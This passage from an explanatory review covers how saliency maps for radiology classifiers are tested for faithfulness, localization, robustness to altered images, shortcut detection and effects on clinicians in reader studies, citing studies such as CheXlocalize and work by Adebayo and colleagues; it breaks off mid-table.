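XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, was the only method that located either disease better than the average outline. It scored 0.224 for pneumothorax, against 0.142 for the average outline, and 0.519 for pneumonia, against 0.465. It also had the most repeatable maps. Tests of localization and repeatability alone would therefore have favored XRAI, but it failed the random-weights test on both sets of films, so its maps depended too little on what the network had learned.

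Networks trained to locate the disease did better than any saliency method. A U-Net, which outlines the diseased area, scored 0.404 for pneumothorax, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes around it, scored 0.596 for pneumonia. Arun's team therefore recommends such networks when the goal is to locate disease. Some saliency methods located the disease no better on a trained network than on an untrained one. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad did better on a network with random weights than on the trained one.

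The localization criterion can penalize a map that accurately shows a model relying on a shortcut. For example, a model may detect pneumothorax from a chest tube, much of which may lie outside the outlined pneumothorax. The study also covered only chest films and two network designs.

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the same criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand showing findings such as fractures and arthritis. Three musculoskeletal radiologists drew the reference boxes. Again, no method met all four criteria, but five of the six passed the random-weights test, including integrated gradients and XRAI, which had failed it on both sets of chest films. The maps scored 0.438 to 0.590 for localizing findings, while the radiologists averaged 0.816. After retraining, the maps overlapped by 0.427 to 0.551. The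 radiologists' overlap of 0.613 is a fairer standard for comparison than perfect agreement.

### Slightly altering the image

To test input sensitivity, the tester alters the film slightly and checks whether the map and the model's score change. A method passes if both change or neither does.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, expressed this as one number, the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC):

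PSC = correlation between D(pᵢ, pᵢ′) and D(mᵢ, mᵢ′)

Here pᵢ and mᵢ are the prediction and map for film i, pᵢ′ and mᵢ′ are those for the altered film, and D measures how different two results are. A PSC of 1 means the map changes most for the films whose predictions change most, and a PSC of 0 means the two changes are unrelated.

The study used 191,229 chest radiographs and 7,022 brain MR images. The researchers used most of the radiographs to train and tune the models, and 202 for the test set. They tested seven saliency methods on two networks that detected five findings.

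In the first experiment, an algorithm searched for tiny changes in pixel values that would reverse the prediction without changing the map. Before the changes, the model scored a film with a finding above a film without it 88% of the time. Afterward, it did so at most 5% of the time, yet the maps still resembled the originals, with similarities of 0.76 to 0.88. In one case, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, fell from 67.1% to 2% while the maps stayed much the same. No method had a PSC above 0.26.

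The second experiment did the opposite, with the algorithm keeping the predictions and pushing the maps toward an arbitrary target, a square in the top right corner. The altered maps resembled the target (0.65 to 0.94) more than the original maps did (0.32 to 0.54), and the PSC was at most 0.13. The low PSC is weak evidence that maps can change independently of predictions, because any correlation is bound to be weak when the predictions hardly vary. The maps' shift toward the corner is much better evidence. Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the brain images.

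Researchers tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its internals. They altered films to fool three models of their own, then gave those films to the prototype. Its accuracy measure fell by an average of 8.6% across four findings, while its saliency maps hardly changed (similarity above 0.88). A hospital could run the same test on a closed product.

Two radiologists who had practiced on 150 labeled pairs then tried to pick out the altered film in each of 270 pairs of original and altered films. The one with 15 years of experience got 121 right (44.8%), and the one with two years got 63 (23.3%). Guessing would have given about 135 right answers. Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the changes are hard to spot, but 63 is too far below 135 to be chance. The less experienced radiologist probably noticed some difference and mistook the original for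 the altered film, unless they left many pairs unanswered.

These results show the worst case, because an algorithm searched for images on which the map or the prediction would change without the other. They prove that a map can stay the same while the prediction reverses, but they don't measure how often this happens on ordinary films. To estimate that, a team should test the map on the variation found in its own scans, such as different exposures and slightly rotated patients.

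### Thirteen methods and 24 metrics

Running many tests doesn't necessarily produce a clear winner. Ma and colleagues ranked 13 saliency methods for a model that predicts the recurrence of head and neck cancer from PET and CT scans. They had data on 651 patients and tested on 163. Of their 24 metrics, ten measured faithfulness, five measured robustness to small changes, three measured the simplicity of the map, and six measured its overlap with the tumor, which they call plausibility. The table shows mean ranks for seven of the methods, where 1 is the best possible rank and 13 is the worst.

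| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| LIME | 5.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Expected gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Plain gradients | 8.4 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

One paper rates integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare the image with a baseline, as the best methods. Both did well on faithfulness, simplicity and plausibility. They were near the bottom on robustness, so an auditor, who needs stable maps, would want a different method.

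The ten metrics also disagreed about each method's faithfulness rank roughly as much as random draws would. Ranks assigned at random from 1 to 13 would have a standard deviation of about 3.7, and the actual standard deviations were between 3.5 and 5.0. The gap between 4.7 for integrated gradients and 5.7 for Grad-CAM therefore means little.

Another weakness of the plausibility ranks is that they may partly reflect the model's input. This included the tumor outline as well as the two scans, and the outline may have made the tumor stand out. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a method that multiplies the gradient by the image had the best ranks, and all three give more weight to parts of the image that differ strongly from a baseline.

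### A limit on SHAP and integrated gradients

Some methods also have a mathematical limit on what their maps can reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline (or its average score, if there are several baselines). A method is linear in their sense if each feature's value depends only on that feature's own effect whenever the model is a sum of separate feature effects.

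Completeness ties the map to a baseline that may be far from the image. For example, two models might each have a score that depends only on the brightness of a marker, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the film. In the first model, the score rises by 0.4 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level. In the second, the score stays level until brightness reaches 0.7, then rises steeply, also gaining 0.4 by 0.8.

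A complete method has to give the marker 0.4 in both models, even though brightening the marker slightly doesn't change the first model's score and changes the second's a lot. If a third model's score rises and then falls back through its starting value at exactly 0.8, the method gives the marker zero, even though the score is highly sensitive to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any feature, image and pair of behaviors near that image. Suppose someone uses only the map to decide whether the score responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the share of responsive cases the person identifies, and specificity the share of unresponsive ones. For any such rule,

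specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

when both are measured on the models where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin does just as well.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of small changes being considered, as a black baseline usually does. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behavior near the image with linear behavior elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are.

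The theorem concerns what is possible across all such models, so it doesn't show that a particular trained pneumothorax detector is one of the bad cases. To see whether training helps, the researchers ran experiments on handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. The experiments included no medical images and tested only single pixels, whereas a radiologist cares about whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test groups.

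*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple models if some features are correlated. It also finds that giving one value to a group of features can avoid the problem. This may be more useful in imaging, where neighboring pixels belong together.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For small enough changes, plain gradients reliably show whether the score responds. Integrated gradients still divides up the difference in score between the image and the baseline, as its formula specifies. But a value of zero in a region doesn't prove that the model would ignore a change there.

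Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a feature's effect directly, by changing the feature and rerunning the model. Suppose the score never changes faster than the pixel does, and the tester wants to know whether a 5% change in one pixel can move the score by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs would detect this about 92% of the time. For ten pixels that can all vary, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs. Because the number of runs grows so quickly, the tester has to ask a narrow question, such as whether the letter in the corner of the image affects the score.

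*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) calculates which tiny changes to an image would shift the model's probabilities most. The result is a pattern of changes across the whole image, which the paper offers as a complement to heat maps.

### When tests or methods disagree

Methods often disagree. Elangovan and Ting cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study on blood smears, maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP had an average overlap of only 0.58.

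When two maps conflict, it is often because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many conflicts to choices such as the baseline or how an absent feature is defined, and considers it usually pointless to ask which map is correct in general. The team should therefore first check that both maps explain the same finding and the same score, and record the baseline, layer and color scaling used for each. This will resolve some conflicts. The team can then drop any method that clearly failed the random-weights test.

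If the maps still disagree, the team can test the regions where they differ. Suppose Grad-CAM marks the top of the lung and integrated gradients marks the collarbone. The team replaces each region in turn with several fills, such as a blur and an average gray, and does the same to an unmarked region of equal size as a control. If replacing the top of the lung lowers the score much more than replacing the control does, whatever the fill, the model relies on that region. If neither region matters alone, the team should replace both together, because either may be enough to keep the score high.

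Agreement between saliency methods is a poor substitute for testing whether a map reflects the model. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* treats agreement between Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and occlusion as stronger grounds for trust than any one of them. Occlusion does add some evidence, but Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use mostly the same calculations, so their agreement adds little. Zhang and colleagues warn that several methods can give consistent maps without any of them being faithful.

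When metrics disagree, averaging the ranks hides the conflict. Before seeing any results, the team should use the requirement statement to decide which metric matters most. The developers of the wrist fracture classifier need to find shortcuts, so they could first exclude methods that fail the random-weights test, then compare the rest by deletion on their 300 films, using two kinds of replacement and a random deletion order as a baseline. An auditor would put stability first, but only among methods that passed the random-weights test.

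The team should report every test it ran, including those in which its preferred method did poorly. Elangovan and Ting want companies to name the saliency method in their submissions to regulators and to check claims of stability with more than one method. If a method does better than a random order with one replacement but worse with another, the team has not shown that its maps are faithful on this model. The team should then keep the maps off the clinical display and answer specific questions by altering the film and rerunning the model.

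## Testing whether a map finds the disease or exposes a shortcut

A faithful map marks the disease only if the model used the disease. A physician who wants help finding a lesion therefore needs to know how often the map marks it, and a developer needs to know whether the map would reveal a shortcut.

### Overlap and hit rate

Researchers usually measure localization by overlap or by hit rate. Overlap, also known as intersection over union (IoU), compares the shape marked by the map with the shape outlined by experts:

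IoU = area inside both shapes / area inside at least one of them

A value of 0 means the shapes don't overlap, and 1 means they match exactly. A saliency map has no outline, so the tester picks a threshold and keeps the pixels above it. The hit rate needs no threshold because it uses only the map's highest point.

Overlap scores penalize coarse maps. Suppose a 20 × 20-pixel nodule lies inside one 32 × 32-pixel cell of Grad-CAM's grid, and the map highlights exactly that cell. The nodule and the cell share 400 pixels and together cover 1,024, so the overlap is 400/1,024, or about 0.39. No map made of whole cells could score higher for this nodule, even if the nodule were at the center of the cell.

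The table gives the highest possible overlap for some other imaginary findings, with the best choice of whole cells for each.

| Finding | Cells lit | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 nodule inside one cell | 1 | 400/1,024 = 0.39 |
| The same nodule, centered where four cells meet | 4 | 400/4,096 = 0.10 |
| Rim of air, 8 × 96, running through three cells | 3 | 768/3,072 = 0.25 |
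| Enlarged heart, simplified to 110 × 90 | 12 | 9,900/12,288 = 0.81 |

An overlap of 0.25 would be perfect for the rim of air but poor for the heart, and averaging over several findings hides this difference.

The hit rate is less strict, but the grid can distort it too. When software blends the cells into a smooth map, the highest point falls at the center of the brightest cell. For the nodule where four cells meet, that center is 16 pixels across and 16 pixels down from the middle of the nodule, which extends only 10 pixels each way. The map therefore counts as a miss, even though it highlighted the right cells.

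A hit also requires only one correct point, so if a patient has two nodules and the peak falls on one, the film counts as a hit even if the map leaves the other unmarked. A team worried about overlooked lesions should score each lesion as well as each film.

### How the threshold changes the ranking

The choice of threshold can change which method scores highest. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained a network to recognize melanoma and compared seven saliency methods on 500 skin images with outlined lesions. Aksoy scaled each map from 0 to 1 and measured its overlap with the lesion outline at different thresholds. The table shows results for five of the methods.

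| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranked fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score did not change. Its maps apparently had only two levels, marked and unmarked, so every threshold produced the same shape. The other methods' maps shrank as the threshold rose, and their overlap shrank too.

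Aksoy proposes combining the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 into one score. On this score, XRAI ranks first with 0.184 and LIME second with 0.141. The score is an area over a range 0.9 wide, so a perfect map would get 0.9, and it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary overlap. It also weights all thresholds equally, including ones no viewer would use.

The same kind of reversal occurs on chest films. When Xiong and colleagues used one fixed threshold for their vision-language models, occlusion beat integrated gradients by 0.204 to 0.132. After they tuned the threshold for each method and model, integrated gradients led by 0.264 to 0.258. Most of the gain for integrated gradients came from marking more of the film, as the share of the experts' box that it covered rose from 22% to 76%.

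A hospital can avoid much of this problem by testing the overlay that its physicians will see, at the vendor's threshold. A development team with no fixed display should choose each method's threshold on separate films before the comparison, and also report the results at two or three other thresholds.

### The chest radiograph benchmark

The reference experiment for localization is CheXlocalize, a 2022 benchmark built on chest radiographs from Stanford. Its researchers tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three types of network, DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4. They ran the other four methods on DenseNet121 only: Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backward through the network, dividing it among the inputs.

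Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test films from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their results set a realistic target for the saliency methods, since even experts don't draw identical outlines. The three radiologists' highest overlap was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally performed best, but all seven methods performed significantly worse than the radiologists. The table compares that combination with the radiologists.

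| Finding | Grad-CAM's overlap | Grad-CAM's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Average of ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Consolidation | 128.1% higher | Not significantly higher |

Consolidation shows why the benchmark needs both overlap and hit rate. Grad-CAM's overlap was more than double the radiologists', so the radiologists' overlap cannot have been above 0.44. Consolidation often has vague borders, so the radiologists may have disagreed about where to draw them. Hit rate doesn't depend on the exact border, and on that measure Grad-CAM had no significant advantage over the radiologists for any finding.

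A good classifier did not guarantee good maps. Given one film with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and one without, the network scored the film with the device higher about 97% of the time. But Grad-CAM's overlap for devices was only 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.355, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9. Long, thin tubes are difficult to outline on a coarse grid.

The researchers found that overlap rose with the size of the finding and fell when the finding was elongated or irregular. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists followed the same pattern. The number of separate lesions had no clear effect on overlap, although on inspection the maps often merged several lesions into one large patch.

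Scores were also lower for small lesions in Aksoy's skin images. Grad-CAM's combined score was 0.046 for small lesions and 0.171 for large ones, while XRAI's was 0.106 and 0.254. The study counted lesions as small if they covered up to about 7% of the image. The imaginary nodule in the worked example is smaller still, covering 0.8% of a 224-pixel film.

CheXlocalize also found that overlap tended to be higher when the model was more confident, and suggests that maps might be safer to use with confident positive predictions. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the overlap analysis blanked the map whenever the model's probability fell below a chosen level, which itself produces some of the correlation. When localization was measured by hit rate, higher confidence went with better localization for only four of the ten findings.

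The results may also overstate how well a typical product's maps would perform, because the researchers averaged the maps from many trained versions of each network. When they used only the best single version for each finding, overlap was worse for all ten findings and the hit rate was worse for six. These lower figures are a better guide for a hospital whose vendor runs one network.

### Newer models

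Existing saliency methods also often miss the evidence that vision-language models use, as Xiong and colleagues found in a stricter test that first checked whether each model had used the area experts marked. They began with films on which experts had drawn a box around a finding, and asked the model whether the finding was present. They kept a question only if it passed three checks:

- the model answered correctly
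- the answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the box
- the answer stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the film

This left 1,880 direct answers across six models. The table shows the average overlap between the experts' boxes and the boxes derived from each map, on three data sets.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.227 |
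| Grad-CAM | 0.345 | 0.085 | 0.203 |
| Occlusion | 0.222 | 0.136 | 0.206 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.117 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
| MedFocus | 0.543 | 0.149 | 0.330 |

Gradient-weighted attention covered between 99.9% and 100% of the experts' boxes on all three data sets, so its own boxes must have taken in almost the entire film. Its overlap of 0.392 on ImaGenome therefore depends more on the size of the experts' boxes than on the method, although it looks like the best of the older methods there and on PadChest-GR. A radiologist would learn nothing from such a map. Testers should always include a box around the whole film as a comparison.

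MedFocus, the method Xiong and colleagues propose, did best on all three data sets. It chooses among anatomical regions defined by ImaGenome, which may help explain its large lead on that data set. On VinDr-CXR it barely beat occlusion. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, many of the older methods did even worse. Grad-CAM++'s overlap on ImaGenome, for example, fell from 0.305 to 0.237.

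Only 2.3% of questions passed the checks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a version trained further on medical data. The rest include wrong answers and poor edits, but also correct answers that didn't depend on the marked finding. So the benchmark evaluates the maps only where the models answered correctly using the marked finding, which may be a small minority of cases.

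### What a good or poor score means

When a map misses the disease, the fault may lie with the model or with the map. The CheXlocalize researchers could not tell which was responsible for their poor scores. The possibilities are these:

| | The map reflects the model | The map does not reflect the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the disease | Good score | Poor score, and the map is at fault |
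| The model used something else | Poor score, and the map has exposed the problem | Usually a poor score, sometimes a good one by luck |

When a map marks something other than the disease, a team that always blames the model could reject a sound pneumothorax detector, but always blaming the map would mean ignoring real evidence of a shortcut. The checks by Xiong and colleagues help to tell whether the model or the map is at fault. If the model's answer changes when the finding is removed from the film and holds when the background changes, the model used the finding, and a map that marks something else is misleading.

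A good score doesn't show that the map is faithful either. The heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal chest film, so a method that always marked the lower middle of the image would find most enlarged hearts, whatever the model had used. Comparing each method with an average outline, as Arun and colleagues did, helps catch this, but XRAI beat that outline and still failed their random-weights test.

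The disease and the shortcut can also occupy the same area. A chest tube often runs through or beside the pneumothorax it treats. If a model relies on the tube, a coarse saliency map could still overlap well with the experts' outline of the pneumothorax.

### How models learn shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training films. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on 158,323 chest radiographs from three hospital systems and found that performance varied with the source of the films. Networks can fail this way by recognizing the hospital. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in machine learning, pneumonia classifiers have relied on the metal tokens visible in films from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

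A token is useful to a classifier when pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. Suppose a developer pools 100 films from hospital A, where 30 patients have pneumonia, with 100 from hospital B, where two do. A classifier that ignores the lungs and gives all films with A's token a high score and all others a low one will rank a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it does no better than chance.

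The risk of a network learning a shortcut is greatest when the films with and without a disease come from different sources, because anything that identifies the source then predicts the label. This can easily happen with a new disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest films had learned shortcuts in preference to signs of the disease.

Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip fracture model that relied on scanner type. A scanner can affect the contrast and grain of the whole image, so a map has no single spot to mark.

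Ordinary accuracy tests don't catch these errors if the test films contain the same shortcut as the training films. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) showed this in *Right for the Wrong Reason* with classifiers trained to detect an enlarged heart. They added an artificial cue to the same share of positive films in the training and test sets, from 0% to 100%, and to none of the negative films. Accuracy rose with the share of films that had the cue, until it was almost perfect.

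### Can a map reveal the shortcut?

Sun and colleagues used three cues that resemble real faults in chest films: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. They selected test films on which adding the cue reversed the prediction, so they knew the classifier had used it. Then they calculated what share of the cue's pixels fell within the highest-scoring tenth of the map, and how much the map changed when they added the cue.

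SHAP did best of the five methods tested on an ordinary network. It marked the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly, probably because the small tag fitted inside one of SHAP's regions and the long lines did not. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. Guided backpropagation marked the cue about as strongly whether or not the classifier relied on it.

Attri-Net, a classifier that predicts directly from maps it generates for each disease, gave the most balanced results and was the only method to mark the bright lines in a way a person could recognize. For checking an ordinary network, Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP. But no people took part in the experiment, and the researchers knew where every cue was, so the results show which maps contain the evidence but not whether a developer would notice it.

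Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs and assess arthritis on knee radiographs. In some training sets, one class always came with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that the networks trained on these sets relied on the cue, trained others that did not, and compared the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

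When a film contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps marked it. On the hand films, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

A map cannot mark the tag on films that lack it, so a developer who looks only at such films gets no warning. For three of the methods, the maps from the faulty and sound networks were rather different on untagged hand films, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. This difference is little help in practice, because a developer has no sound copy of the network for comparison and maps also differ between two ordinary training runs.

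The maps also gave false alarms. On tagged hand films, maps from networks that did not rely on the tag still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of a network that did. Guided backpropagation was the worst in this respect on both kinds of radiograph. This fits its tendency to trace edges, since a printed tag has sharp ones. A highlighted letter on a map is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that the model used it.

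To see how people would interpret the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings for a model that relied on a shortcut.

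| Explanation | No warning | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad maps made participants a little more cautious, but even after a warning, the typical participant was undecided about the faulty model. Participants tended to reject it only when they had both the warning and TCAV, a method that tests how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

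The model in this part of the study identified dog breeds, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about radiology. A radiologist would know that a letter in the corner has nothing to do with arthritis, but a radiologist reading one film at a time has less chance to spot a pattern than someone reviewing a model as a whole.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. The disagreement matters less because a team doesn't have to rely on maps alone.

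### Tests that work better

The most direct check is to test the classifier on films from another hospital. If it depends on hospital A's token, its accuracy should fall at a hospital that doesn't use the token. A team with pooled data can start by calculating accuracy separately for each hospital, which requires no new films. In the pneumonia example, that alone would reduce the token's apparent success from 76% to 50%.

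A fall in accuracy at another hospital doesn't identify the cause, because patients, scanners and disease severity also differ between hospitals. A classifier can also stay accurate while using a shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so a classifier that relies on the tube may do well at all of them. To test for this, the team needs films that show the disease or the tube alone, such as an untreated pneumothorax or a tube still in place after the lung has re-expanded.

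Developers can edit images to test one suspected cue at a time. Adebayo and colleagues add the cue to films that lack it and that the model assigns to another class, then calculate how often the prediction switches to the class associated with the cue. Suppose the developers of a wrist fracture classifier suspect that it relies on the letter "R" to predict a fracture. They paste the letter onto 200 films that the classifier labels normal. If 174 of the predictions change to "fracture", the score is 174/200, or 0.87.

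Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as dependent on a cue if the score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They chose these limits to get clear-cut examples, so a hospital shouldn't treat 0.5 as acceptable. The developers should also paste an "L" of the same size and brightness onto the same films. If the "L" changes as many predictions as the "R", the classifier is reacting to any added object, not specifically to the "R".

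Editing in the other direction tests whether the classifier relies on the fracture. The team removes the fracture from films that the classifier flagged correctly and checks whether the flag disappears. A radiologist should review a sample of the edited films first, because an editor that leaves part of the fracture behind would make a sound classifier look faulty.

The table suggests films and edits for three kinds of cue.

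| Suspected cue | Films that separate it from the disease | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital marker | Films with and without the disease from each hospital | Erase the marker or swap it for another hospital's |
| Chest tube | Pneumothorax without a tube, tube without pneumothorax | Erase the tube or add one |
| Scanner type | Films with and without the disease from each scanner | Difficult, because the whole image differs |

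These tests require a suspected shortcut, and saliency maps can help to find one. The developers should look at maps of many films from every hospital, scanner and X-ray room, including plenty that the model classified correctly. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for a suspected cue on films that contain it and for the class it is thought to predict. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a more systematic approach, which labels both the affected images and the network's internal features that respond to the cue, so developers can train the network to stop using it.

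Imaging records can reveal possible shortcuts that no saliency map will show. The team can list the scanner, room, patient position and age for each film and check which of them predict the label. If portable films make up 60% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative ones, recognizing a portable film could help the classifier predict the label, so the team should measure its accuracy on portable films alone.

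## Testing what a map does to clinicians' decisions

Even a saliency map that reflects the model and marks the disease can make clinicians' decisions worse, for instance if clinicians stop searching once they reach the colored area. Researchers test for this with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret similar cases with and without an aid.

The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (the standard grade of suspicion for breast cancer) that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated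 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Anchoring is the pull of early information on later judgments. A physician who sees the software's score before the film may let that score influence their reading. Reading the film first gives only partial protection, because wrong advice can still persuade a physician to give up a correct first impression. Physicians also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because a machine produced it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

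### What a sound reader study needs

To separate the effect of a saliency map from that of the AI's advice, a reader study needs a condition in which physicians see the advice without the map. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The map added 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, the map would have appeared to account for the full six-point difference between reading without AI and reading with both the prediction and the map.

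The study also has to include cases where the AI's advice is wrong, and the researchers should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The table shows why, using a hypothetical map that raises physicians' accuracy slightly when the AI is right and lowers it by more when the AI is wrong.

| | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | Overall, if AI is right on 70% of films | Overall, if AI is right on 95% of films |
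|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 90% | 50% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Advice and map | 93% | 40% | 77.1% | 90.4% |

The map affects physicians in the same way with both AIs, but it lowers their overall accuracy with the weaker one and raises it with the better one. Researchers usually include far more wrong advice than a hospital would see, because a test with 80 films and a 5% error rate would have only four cases with wrong advice. The overall accuracy in such a test is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in practice. Separate figures for right and wrong advice are more useful, although the frequent errors may affect these too by making physicians more skeptical of the software.

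The test should use real saliency maps, and any wrong advice should be an error the model actually made, shown with the map generated for it. Clinicians may find an invented error with a hand-drawn map easier or harder to spot than a real one.

Researchers should randomize which films each physician sees with a map and in what order. If every physician reads without maps first, improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the maps.

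### How reading order can inflate a result

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest benefits of saliency maps. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which means about one error per reader instead of about 30, and their reading time fell by about 25%.

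By the second reading, however, the radiologists had already seen every image. They may have remembered the difficult ones, and they would have caught some careless mistakes just by looking again. People also tend to read an image faster the second time. If the radiologists had reached 99% on a second reading without maps, for example, the maps would account for only 0.9 of the 3.2 percentage points. Nady and colleagues did not test a second reading without maps, so we don't know how much the maps contributed.

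The images probably made the problem worse. The model's test set also had 912 images, 38 from each of 24 patients. If the radiologists read this set, recognizing a patient's cancer on one image would have helped them with that patient's other images.

The study also had no condition in which radiologists saw the model's answer without a map. A map may reveal the answer, since a bright patch over a nodule suggests that the model predicted cancer. The models were right on about 99% of their test images, so radiologists could have improved simply by guessing the model's answer from the map and agreeing with it.

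Researchers can avoid the order problem by using different images for each condition, or by having half the readers start with maps and half without. A washout period of several weeks between readings makes individual images harder to remember, but readers keep the skill they gained in the first reading.

Reading order can also bias a study against the aid. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs, first with boxes around suspected nodules and at least two weeks later without them. On films with a correct box, the radiologists' accuracy was 83.3% to 99.0% with boxes and 63.5% to 82.3% without. Practice can't explain this difference, because it should have improved accuracy in the second session. The radiologists also took 4.9 seconds longer per film with boxes, which may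 be partly because they were still unfamiliar with the task.

### Mammograms with altered advice

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM maps reduce automation bias among specialists. AuntMinnieEurope reports in *AI can mislead radiologists* that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice and Grad-CAM maps.

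The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the advice before deciding, which tested for automation bias. In the other half, the radiologist saw it after a first reading, and the researchers counted how often radiologists abandoned a correct impression for the wrong recommendation. They classed this as a form of anchoring.

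| Error | AI advice alone | AI advice and map |
|---|---|---|
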